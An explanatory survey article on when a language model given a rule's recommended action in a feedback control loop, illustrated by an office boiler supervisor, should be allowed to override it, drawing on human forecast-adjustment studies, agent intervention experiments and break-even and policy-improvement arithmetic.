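# When a language model may override a rule's recommended action in feedback control

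## What does it mean for a language model to override a rule in a feedback loop?

Feedback control steers a system by repeatedly measuring it, computing an action from the measurement and carrying the action out. Thermostats, cruise control and aircraft flight control all work this way. In most such systems, a fixed rule, such as a formula or a list of if-then instructions, computes the action. In recent years, researchers have also put large language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next, into feedback systems. Some replace the rule with a model, while others combine the two. This section covers one such combination, in which the model receives the rule's recommended action at every step and can either follow it or override it with a different action.

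### A heating loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses a furnace and a thermostat to explain the parts of a feedback loop. The house is the process, the room temperature is its output, heat leaking outdoors is the disturbance, and the desired temperature is the setpoint.

An office building adds a layer. In its boiler room a controller reads the temperature of the radiator water every few seconds and moves a valve to hold the water at a target value, its setpoint. A slower supervisor picks that setpoint every fifteen minutes. Suppose it uses this formula, in degrees Celsius:

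water setpoint = 30 + (20 − outdoor temperature) + 5 × (21 − room temperature)

With 0 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the formula gives a setpoint of 55 °C. The two temperatures are the measured state, and the setpoint is the supervisor's action. Wind, sunshine and a crowded meeting room are disturbances because they change the room temperature regardless of what the supervisor does. There is also a delay, since radiators and walls may take an hour to pass on the extra heat. The room temperature at any moment therefore reflects earlier actions.

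The loop is also closed, because the water warms the room and the room temperature goes back into the formula. According to a textbook summary from Caltech, a closed loop consists of systems connected in a cycle, and it is stable when bounded disturbances give bounded errors.

A language model can only be used in a control loop that gives it enough time to respond. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It reports that control loops in these plants run on timescales from seconds, for fast air dampers, to several minutes, for switching chillers on and off. One chiller-control system in the review needed about two seconds per control step, which is too slow for many fast loops but makes almost no difference to a supervisor that acts four times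 an hour.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) bases its survey of the field on a split between a language model that slowly adjusts goals and limits and a fast, certified controller that keeps the plant stable. In the paper's mathematical model, the language model's last choice stays in force until the next successful call, so a timeout at the wrong moment can leave an outdated setpoint running.

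### Recommendation, override and departure

The heating formula is a rule, meaning a procedure that always computes the same action from the same measured state. The recommended action is the one the rule computes at a given step, which the language model receives before it chooses an action.

Suppose the facility manager types into the building log, "Closed tomorrow, water main repair." The formula takes only the two temperatures as inputs, so at five the next morning, with 0 °C outside and 20 °C inside, it still gives 55 °C. A language model that receives the temperatures, the recommended action and the log can send 35 °C instead. This is an override, a step at which the action carried out differs from the recommended action because the model changed it. The departure size is the difference between 55 °C and 35 °C, or 20 °C. If the model overrides at 24 of that day's 96 steps, the override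 rate is 25%.

If *x* is the measured state at a step, *R* is the rule and *u* is the action carried out, then the recommended action is *R(x)* and the departure size is |*u* − *R(x)*|. The override rate is the share of steps at which *u* differs from *R(x)* because of the model's choice.

A different note, "forty visitors at ten", would let the model lower the water temperature before the room warms up. Control engineers call this feedforward control. ISA's *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory* describes the manual version, in which an operator watches a disturbance enter the process and adjusts for it directly.

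Both measures need careful interpretation in a closed loop, because each recommendation already reflects the effects of earlier overrides. If the model keeps the water at 35 °C and the room cools to 17 °C, the formula's recommendation rises to 70 °C. The departure size grows from 20 to 35 °C, although the model's choice has not changed. Comparing an override with the recommendation made at the same time therefore cannot show whether the override helped. The fair comparison is with the rule-alone baseline, in which the same building goes through the same weather and closure but the recommended action is always carried out.

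### Four arrangements

The table distinguishes four of the ways a language model and a rule can share a loop, according to which one determines the final action. It uses the morning of the closure as the example.

| Arrangement | Language model | Rule | At 5 a.m., 0 °C outside, 20 °C inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Accepts or replaces the recommended action | Computes the recommended action | Rule gives 55 °C; model sends 35 °C |
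| Veto | Proposes an action | Admits or refuses it | Model proposes 35 °C; rule refuses anything below 40 °C |
| Parameter | Sets the rule's inputs or coefficients | Computes the action | Model changes the 21 in the formula to 15; rule gives 25 °C |
| Model alone | Chooses the action | None, or a fallback | Model sends 35 °C without seeing a recommendation |

The last three are comparisons for the override arrangement, and their results do not automatically apply to it. A model that controls a building's heating badly on its own may still do well when it starts from a sensible recommendation, and a model that does well on its own may only worsen a good rule's results by overriding it.

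*Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes an example of the veto arrangement. A small language model picks one of five power settings for a thermal system, and a layer of symbolic rules screens the choice before it reaches the system.

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe the parameter arrangement, in which a language model sets the controller's parameters. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for the three gains of a PID controller, a standard controller that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The simulated plant had to rise to its target in under a second and overshoot it by less than 20%. With the model's gains, it rose in time and overshot by about 20%, right at the limit. The model set the gains once, before the loop ran.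 In the online variant, a model sees performance figures and revises the gains while the loop runs. In both cases, the controller computes each action using the model's gains.

Several studies test the model alone. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), models receive the current temperature, the ambient temperature and the setpoint, and return commands for a heater and a fan. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Song and colleagues in which a language model ran a building's heating and cooling about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) compares controllers that use language models, including GPT-5, with one that follows Guideline 36, a set of fixed engineering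 rules for building air systems.

In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones every fifteen minutes, and a rule supplies the setpoints only when the model's answer fails validation. The rule is therefore a fallback rather than a recommendation for the model to weigh. If "the rule" instead means the equipment's own controllers, ThermoLLM could be called a parameter arrangement, since setpoints are inputs to those controllers. The classification depends on which layer of control is treated as the rule, and that has to be settled before results are compared.

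### What existing catalogues allow

In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) catalogue thirteen ways to couple a language model with executable rules. In all thirteen, the rules send requests to the model and evaluate its answers as data. They chose this direction for accountability. Their catalogue therefore doesn't include a model that can override a rule, though three of the patterns are close enough to be instructive.

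"Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" is the veto arrangement. Handschuh and colleagues have no measurement that isolates its effect.

In "Division by Competence", the rules decide the cases they cover, and a model assesses the rest before a person takes over. This works because the rule engine can return "unknown". A heating formula always produces a number for any pair of temperatures, including 55 °C for an empty building. Its output doesn't show that the morning of the closure is unusual, so in the override arrangement the language model has to notice this by itself.

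"Fail-Safe Union" comes closest to a model overriding a rule. Rules and a model each give a verdict on a payment, and the strictest one applies, so the model can prevail over the rules to hold a payment but not to release one. Handschuh and colleagues report figures from a hackathon project that used Apertus v1.5 8B, a small open model, on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which should not be paid. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, the code checks alone paid 89, and the union paid none. The union also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, against 2 for the model alone. It did worse in a blind run before the team added later checks, paying 29 of 600.

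In these decisions, no payment changed the state on which the next decision was based. The pattern also needs a safe direction in which to err, and its designers advise against it where both kinds of error are about equally harmful. Heating often has no such direction, since too little heat can freeze the pipes and too much wastes fuel.

The catalogue also lists a failure called "Silent Rule Override", in which ordinary software outside the rules changes a verdict before the rules receive it. For example, a text filter might turn "no" into "yes". In one system that Handschuh and colleagues inspected, the software recorded a "yes" when it could not reach the model. No model overrides a rule in these cases, but the software's changes can distort a count of overrides. If software raises the model's 35 °C to 40 °C, or replaces a garbled answer with 55 °C, a log of final setpoints will mix the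 software's changes with the model's. To separate them, the log needs to record the recommended action, the model's choice and the action carried out.

In *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined how much authority designers grant language models, surveying 39 studies of models that help manage computing services, from data centres to devices near the user. They distinguished specifying an action from selecting, authorising and executing it. They found that models often specify actions, while other components usually handle the remaining steps. In one scheduling system, for instance, a model proposes where jobs should run and an optimiser enforces the capacity limits.

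The highest level of authority Wu and colleagues found was bounded control. A system called ARM lets a model select and start repairs, but only through a restricted interface, and its operators can require human approval for particular actions. Authority in these systems depends on the specific action and its risks, and the number of agents or the depth of their planning is a poor guide to it.

Override authority defines what the model may change, by how much, how often and under what conditions. In the office building, it might allow the model to lower the water setpoint by at most 20 °C, and only when the log records a closure. A designer can enforce these limits with a clamp, which caps how far the model may depart from the rule's recommended action, or with a gate, a deterministic check that must pass before an override takes effect.

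The survey also warns about what to measure. In one of its studies, a system that wrote repair scripts for failing services completed 71.9% of its tasks, but only 25% of its repairs succeeded. An override has to be judged by whether it restores the state, not by whether the action was carried out.

### Reasons for and against

The argument for overrides is that some events fall outside what the rule's designer modeled. A designer who anticipates closures can add a closure switch to the heating formula and let the language model set it. This is the parameter arrangement, in which the rule still does the arithmetic. But a building log may also record that plasterers need the east wing at 18 °C until Friday, or that a pump rattles above 60 °C, and designers don't build a switch for each of these. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* points out that a language model can use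 such text without an engineer coding every relationship by hand.

Neubauer and colleagues also judge language models most useful when the hard part is interpreting documents, logs and people's intentions, and least useful when the inputs are clean and the objective is numerical. Most steps in a heating loop are of the latter kind, which suggests that a good model would rarely override the rule.

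They nonetheless advise against the override arrangement in practice. For controllers that optimise with a physical model of the building, they write that the language model "must not override the physics solver", and they require a hard-coded fallback. They base this advice more on a lack of evidence than on overrides that went wrong. Of the 15 heating and cooling control studies in their review, 12 ran only in simulation. They describe the boundary as reflecting current evidence and risk rather than a permanent limit on capability.

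Inconsistency is the objection with the most direct support. A rule gives the same action for the same state, but a language model can give different outputs for identical prompts, as Du and Chan stress. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) compares two ways of adjusting the settings of a simulated programme against loneliness. A formula that used a language model's diagnoses did 11.7% better than a language model that adjusted the settings directly. The model acting directly also did slightly worse than a policy that never changed, with a loneliness score of 0.687 against 0.674 (lower is better). Part of the gap between the formula and the model may be due to a cap on the formula, which could move a setting by at most 0.05 per update, while the model had no such limit. The experiment compares a parameter arrangement with a model alone, so it does not test what the same model would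 have done if it had seen the formula's answer.

Delay matters less at the slower pace of a supervisor, but it still matters. Neubauer and colleagues report response times of seconds to minutes for systems in which a model takes several steps and uses tools. By the time such a system responds, the measurement it used is old.

Unjustified confidence is harder to remove through engineering. Neubauer and colleagues cite a fault-diagnosis model that named nearly every fault correctly but gave wrong causes for them. Handschuh and colleagues classify plausible but wrong answers as failures that can't be detected by checking the reply alone, and they advise never using a model's own confidence to decide when it takes over from the rules. In the office building, a model that finds "closed tomorrow" in a week-old log entry may send 35 °C to a full office, and its explanation will read just as well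 as the one it gave when the entry was current.

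## What happens when people override formulas and automatic recommendations?

Discussions of expert judgement and formulas usually start with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians predict people's behaviour better than simple statistics do. Meehl also gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula.

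The broken leg justifies an override because the formula doesn't have it as an input and because it practically decides the outcome. It is also rare. If it happened every week, a statistician would add it to the formula, and nobody would need to correct the prediction by hand. In the office building, the note about the water main repair justifies an override for the same reasons, but a chilly room doesn't, because the formula already uses the room temperature.

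The harder question is whether people can tell a broken leg from a hunch.

### Experts with and without the formula

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Most concerned reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in education. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covers many more studies of health and behaviour. It found that formulas and other mechanical procedures were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

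Most of this evidence comes from people predicting on their own, which corresponds to the model-alone arrangement. It does not show whether they would have improved on the formula's answer if they had seen it.

In a study by Melton, one of Meehl's sources, fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. An equation made the same predictions from only high-school rank and an aptitude score. The counselors had both of these, several further tests and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven of them were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were not significantly better. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation, though this result was only borderline significant. However, poor predictors who could use the equation's table did as well as good ones. Seeing the recommendation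 therefore helped weak judges, but being free to depart from it seems to have reduced accuracy. An experiment that compared the counselors only with their own unaided predictions would have found only the improvement.

### How large, and in which direction

In many companies, software predicts demand for each product from past sales, and planners can adjust the forecasts for promotions, weather or news from customers. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

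*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier working paper from the same project, reports that planners at three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, while those at a retailer adjusted 8% to 14% of their weekly ones. The table shows the errors before and after adjustment, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
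|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because some were badly wrong. The retailer's planners had a low override rate, but their upward adjustments got the direction right no more often than chance and doubled the error.

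Fildes and colleagues treat the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the planner's information was, since planners with weak information tend to hedge. At the manufacturers, large upward adjustments went in the right direction 74% of the time and small ones 55%. This is not a reason to make bolder changes, because doubling a small adjustment would not have given the planner better information. Adjustments in the right direction that stopped short of the actual outcome improved accuracy in every group, but the retailer's planners often raised a forecast so far that leaving it alone would have been more accurate.

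Planners also make many adjustments without any special information. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which forecasters changed statistical forecasts despite having no information to add, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, by Lim and O'Connor (1995), people kept making changes while a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

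Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, usually helped, but upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm.

### When people know something the formula doesn't

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) gives the best evidence on human overrides, because it compares them with following the rule alone. A car parts retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from its stores, and its merchants rejected more than half of the tool's choices. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer carried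 out the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The tool has little sales history for a new part, while merchants can ask suppliers how it is selling. During the warranty period, dealers handle repairs and order parts directly from manufacturers, so suppliers know about early demand that isn't in the retailer's data. This is close to Meehl's condition. Overall profitability fell because the merchants also overrode the tool on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

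FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports similar behaviour in a study by Choi, Forker and colleagues, also at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode 48% of the stocking recommendations in one product category. They probably shouldn't have overridden in 38% of all decisions, which leaves roughly 10% in which an override was right. In about another 10%, they left alone a recommendation they might have improved. On these figures, the managers overrode about half of the recommendations that needed changing and about half of those that didn't, little better than overriding at random. They did better with new products and those with volatile demand.

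Managers made worse decisions under pressure from independent store owners, who had different interests and often wanted to hold less stock. When managers overrode a recommendation for an independent store, they lowered it 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and often left out products that would probably have sold.

The evidence on hiring comes from a weaker study design. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. After testing began, the sample included 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. A manager made an exception by hiring someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job, for example a yellow ahead of a green. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner,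 even when the applicant pools had similar scores. In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by being more productive.

The study did not assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. Its data also leave out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Nor can the study compare the managers' choices with hiring by the test alone, because the firms did not require managers to follow the scores. But people hired with the test's help stayed substantially longer than people hired without it. As with Melton's counselors, a recommendation can improve decisions even if many departures from it are mistakes.

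### Changing the input or improving the rule

In a later experiment at a chain selling spare parts, merchants could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm, which still computed the stocking decision. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profitability by 4.92% on average over automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix.

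In this experiment, people adjusted the rule's inputs, as the model does in the parameter arrangement. The override experiment lost money and this one made money, but they involved different decisions and tools, so they don't establish that people should adjust inputs and leave the output to the rule. No trial has yet given the same merchants both kinds of authority over the same products. Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily bring more profit. The forecasting studies measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether the adjustments increased profit.

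The quality of the rule also matters. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, a study of car loans, local salespeople adjusted the interest rates on a central price list and raised profits by an estimated 11%. In a simulation from the same study, a centralised, data-driven pricing system could have raised them by up to another 20%, so the original price list left a lot of room for improvement. The retailer's planners in the 2006 working paper may also have been improving on a weak rule, since repeating the last week's sales figure would have beaten the software's forecast on average. Frequent overrides can be a sign that the rule needs repair. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, for example, uses supermarket managers' changes to automatic orders to improve the ordering system.

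Letting people override an algorithm can make them more willing to use it, which gives companies a reason to permit overrides even when the overrides themselves are not good. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, and were paid for accuracy. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result.

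Letting people modify the algorithm led more of them to use it instead of their own forecasts, which were usually worse. This result doesn't show that their changes made the algorithm more accurate. A language model in a control loop can't make the same choice between the algorithm and its own judgment, because the designer decides whether it receives the recommendation. Whether models distrust algorithms as people do is a separate question.

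### Which of these causes apply to a language model?

Inconsistency is the human problem that carries over most directly to language models, which also often treat identical cases differently. This alone is reason to expect some unnecessary overrides, whether or not models resemble people in other ways.

A language model could plausibly see patterns in noise, but this needs its own test. The heating supervisor gets a new room temperature every fifteen minutes, and some of the changes are just noise. A model can write a sensible-sounding explanation for any of them. A simple test, based on the forecasting experiments, is to give the model only the recommendation and the rule's own inputs, and count how often it still overrides.

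Overconfidence also has to be measured separately for each model. The planners tended to be too optimistic about sales, but there is no reason to assume that a model supervising a boiler has a corresponding bias. Even a known bias may disappear or change when the developer trains a new version of the model.

Findings about people's wish to act are harder to apply to a language model. Planners in the four companies adjusted forecasts in meetings held for that purpose, which may have encouraged them to change something. Prompting a model at every step to decide whether to alter the recommendation could have a similar effect. But a model has no job to justify, and a designer can reword a prompt far more easily than a company can change its meetings. Studies of people give designers a reason to check whether a model makes unnecessary changes, but can't be used to predict how often it will.

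A model has no bonus and no store owner to please, but it may read messages from people who want something. An occupant who complains in the building log every morning could influence it much as the store owners influenced the managers. Testing this would also require an experiment.

People and models differ most in their access to information. A merchant can phone a supplier, but a model has only its training and whatever the designer lets it read or look up. If it sees just the two temperatures and the recommended action, it can't discover an unusual fact that the formula leaves out, so its overrides can help only where the formula uses those temperatures poorly. If it can also read the building log, it may find such facts, along with old and mistaken entries.

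A language model's mistakes may also be more uniform than people's. The 445 hiring managers had different habits, so some of their errors would have offset one another across a firm. But a company that installs the same model in a hundred buildings may get the same wrong override in all of them on the same cold morning.

Most of the human studies did not involve a closed loop. A planner's forecast has little effect on what customers want next month, and hiring one applicant doesn't change the next applicant's score. Supermarket ordering comes closer to a closed loop. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, by Özdemir and Tenhiälä, examines staff who reduce automatic orders and the "self-inflicted stockouts" that can follow. When a shelf is empty, the sales record leaves out what customers wanted but couldn't buy. A manager who cuts an order too far may then see low sales and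 take them as proof that the cut was right.

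## When is departing from the rule worth it?

Whether overriding the rule helps overall depends on how often the rule fails, how often overrides correct those failures, and how often they replace a correct action with a wrong one.

Suppose the formula alone controls the office building's boiler on 1,000 winter mornings and fails on 100 of them, a failure rate *p* of 0.1. A morning counts as a failure if the offices are too cold at nine o'clock or if the boiler has heated an empty building. A language model with override authority prevents 60 of those 100 failures, a recovery rate *r* of 0.6, but causes failures on 45 of the other 900 mornings, a disruption rate *d* of 0.05. The net gain is 15 good mornings. If the disruption rate is 0.10 instead, the model causes 90 failures to prevent 60, and the formula alone would have been better.

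In general:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In the example, the break-even failure rate is 7.7% at the lower disruption rate and 14.3% at the higher one. The formula's 10% lies between them.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity for extra calls to a language model and shows that the required ratio of recovery to disruption rises quickly with the initial success rate. If 75% of cases already succeed, the recovery rate must be more than 3 times the disruption rate for the extra calls to help. If 95% succeed, it must be more than 19 times as high. A model overriding a rule that succeeds in 95% of cases would therefore lower the overall success rate if it spoiled more than one in 19 of those successes, even if it repaired every failure.

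Some models come close to that on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) measured what happens when recent models, including DeepSeek V3.1, revise their own answers. They changed at most 2.1% of correct answers to wrong ones on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check, but up to 13.25% on two harder benchmarks. These tests involved single answers, with no rule to override and no feedback loop. If the same rates applied to the heating formula, the model would have to fix 19% of failures to break even at the 2.1% rate, and an impossible 119% at the 13.25% rate.

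The two rates also depend on the set-up, including which model reads the other's work. Reitich gave two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, the same 500 arithmetic problems, each with the other's worked solution to read. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed only 10 right ones to wrong. The rates can also shift with the mix of cases, so a designer shouldn't rely on measurements made months earlier.

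Measuring how many correct decisions overrides spoil and how many wrong ones they repair requires comparing the same cases with and without overrides. In an older experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after revising its answers. These totals don't show whether it spoiled 8 correct answers and repaired none of the nine wrong ones, spoiled 17 and repaired all nine, or did something in between.

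### A test on language-model agents

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) states the break-even condition in this form and tests it on agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps. At each step, a smaller model called the critic estimates how likely the agent is to fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, usually 60%, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again or adds a warning to the agent's input.

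In this set-up, the system corrects a language model by asking it to try again. It doesn't supply a different action, and there is no rule. The measured rates therefore can't be applied to a heating formula, although the arithmetic can.

The critic predicted failure well. On tasks kept out of its training, it rated a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.936). Yet its interventions improved none of the three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GLM-4.7 at best matched its score without intervention, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to below 39% under every variant. The table shows the results for the third agent, Qwen-3-8B, when the intervention was to undo the last action.

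| When the system intervened | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| As often as the critic, without its predictions | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate passed 60% | 51.0% |
| When the critic's estimate passed 70% | 54.0% |

Intervening based on the critic's predictions scored about two points higher than intervening equally often without them, and waiting until after step 5 did about as well as the critic. These small gaps may be noise, since the 60% threshold averaged 54.7% over three runs in the paper's main results, but the harm from frequent random intervention is too large to be noise.

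All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent already had right. In one case, the agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, the agent began searching, and the critic kept interrupting until the agent ran out of steps without answering.

Better prediction would have had a limited effect. A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so *d* would be zero and the gain would be *p* × *r*. For Qwen-3-8B, Vasudev and colleagues put this maximum gain at 7.7 percentage points. Since the agent failed 43% of the time, a perfect critic would have prevented only about 18% of its failures. A model that correctly predicts a failure still has to find a better action, such as the right temperature for the office building when 55 °C is wrong.

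Interventions did better where failure was common. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the agents succeeded 6% to 16% of the time on their own. The best variants raised the three agents' success rates by 2.8, 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points, but only the first gain was statistically significant.

Vasudev and colleagues had predicted that gain from a pilot. They ran 50 tasks with and without intervention, counted repairs and disruptions, and estimated a failure rate of 89%, a recovery rate (*r*) of 12% and a disruption rate (*d*) of 56%. With those values of *r* and *d*, intervention breaks even at a failure rate of 82%, which is below the estimated 89%. The method takes little work and suits a control loop with a good simulator, but 50 cases are few. With an 11% success rate, each run of the pilot had only five or six successes from which to estimate *d*. When the rule is good, failures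 are scarce instead, and 50 mornings with a 10% failure rate contain about five from which to estimate *r*.

The paper's pooled counts of repairs and disruptions also don't fit its main results. The counts imply net gains for Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and a second benchmark combined, but the measured success rates, which are better evidence, show no gains.

Anyone who repeats the pilot on a control loop has to decide when to count a failure. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors they made in computer and web tasks without help. Feedback rules also correct themselves. An office at 19 °C at seven o'clock may reach 21 °C by nine because the rule has already raised the water temperature. If the designer counts the cold office at seven as a failure, the model gets credit for warming that the rule was about to produce.

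### From whole runs to single steps

The break-even condition counts each run as either a success or a failure. In control, success is usually a matter of degree, measured by quantities such as fuel cost or hours of discomfort, and a model may make dozens of decisions in one run. The performance difference lemma divides the overall change in performance among those decisions.

Whether an override is worth it depends on its advantage. Suppose the model sends 35 °C at five o'clock, and the formula takes over again fifteen minutes later and stays in charge. If this single override is expected to save €0.40 compared with leaving the formula in charge throughout, counting fuel and any later discomfort, its advantage is €0.40. The advantage of action *u* in state *s* is written *A*(*s*, *u*).

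The lemma then states:

value with overrides − value of the rule alone = expected sum of *A*(*s*, *u*) over all steps

The states in this sum are those the system reaches with the overrides in force.

To prove this, let *V*(*s*) be the value that the rule alone would collect from state *s* until the end of the run. The advantage of a step is the expected reward at that step, plus *V* of the next state, minus *V* of the present one. When we sum the advantages over a run, each *V* between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the total reward of the run minus *V* at the start, which is the difference between the two totals. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves a version in which later rewards count for less. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives one for runs of fixed length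 and traces the lemma to work by Howard in 1960.

A step that follows the rule has an advantage of zero, so only overrides contribute:

change in value = number of steps × override rate × mean advantage of the overrides

If the model overrides the formula in 24 of a day's 96 steps and each override saves €0.40 on average, the building saves €9.60. If the model makes another 24 overrides that lose €0.50 each, the building ends the day €2.40 worse off than under the formula alone.

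An override rate alone is therefore not very informative. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a closed-loop task, a game in which a player must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. A controller trained by reinforcement learning chose each move. When the controller was uncertain, a Qwen language model received the move as an "autopilot suggestion" and could keep or replace it. This is close to overriding a rule, except that the recommendation came from a learned controller rather than a fixed rule.

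On maps of the size it had trained on, the controller reached the goal in 79% to 93% of runs, and the language models raised this by at most one percentage point. On smaller maps the controller almost always failed, and the system consulted the language model at every step. On the 5×5 maps, a model with 14 billion parameters overrode 47% of the moves and reached the goal in 1% of runs, while one with 32 billion overrode 48% and reached it in 87%, so the larger model's overrides helped far more. Models playing without the controller scored near zero on the test maps, so testing a model alone would not have shown the gain.

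The lemma also requires advantages to be measured in the states that occur when the model's overrides are used. If a night of overrides lets the offices cool to 17 °C, the next override has to be judged at 17 °C. The offices may never get that cold under the formula alone, in which case the building's past records contain no such state. An engineer who scores the overrides against those records would then be averaging over the wrong states.

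The definition of a state matters just as much. A state has to include everything that affects what happens next, including anything the model reads and the rule doesn't. Suppose that overriding the rule by sending 35 °C on a cold morning saves €10 when the building is closed and costs €40 when it is open, and that the building is closed one day in 50. If the state consists only of the two temperatures, it doesn't distinguish open mornings from closed ones, and the override loses €39 on average. If the state also includes the building log, the model can override the rule only when the building is closed, as with Meehl's broken leg.

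### Limiting how often the model acts

Designers rarely know these advantages beforehand, so reinforcement learning researchers have studied how far one can depart from a trusted policy and still guarantee a result. A policy is any way of choosing actions based on states.

Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, in which the system follows the new policy with a small probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. This limits how often the new policy acts, but not how far its actions depart from the old policy's. If the model chooses 35 °C and the rule 55 °C, the boiler receives 35 °C whenever the model's policy is selected. Kakade and Langford's theorem doesn't cover averaging the two temperatures to 45 °C.

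A small α helps because the system then spends most of its time in states that the old policy produces, where the designer can measure how good the new policy's actions are. Let *Ā* be their average advantage over those states, *R* the largest possible reward per step, and γ the discount factor, the weight given to the next step relative to the present one. If *Ā* is positive, choosing

α = (1 − γ) × *Ā* / (4*R*)

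guarantees an improvement of at least *Ā*²/(8*R*), on a scale where a perfect run scores *R*.

For a heating supervisor that acts every fifteen minutes, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly a day. Suppose *R* is 1 and *Ā* is 0.1. That *Ā* is generous, because it means one action typically shifts the score by a tenth of the whole scale. Then α is 0.00025, so the model may choose one action in 4,000, or about one every six weeks, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. This is a worst-case bound, and a much larger α might work well in practice. But when γ is above 0.5, the bound cannot guarantee that handing every decision to the new policy will improve the score, however large the policy's average advantage.

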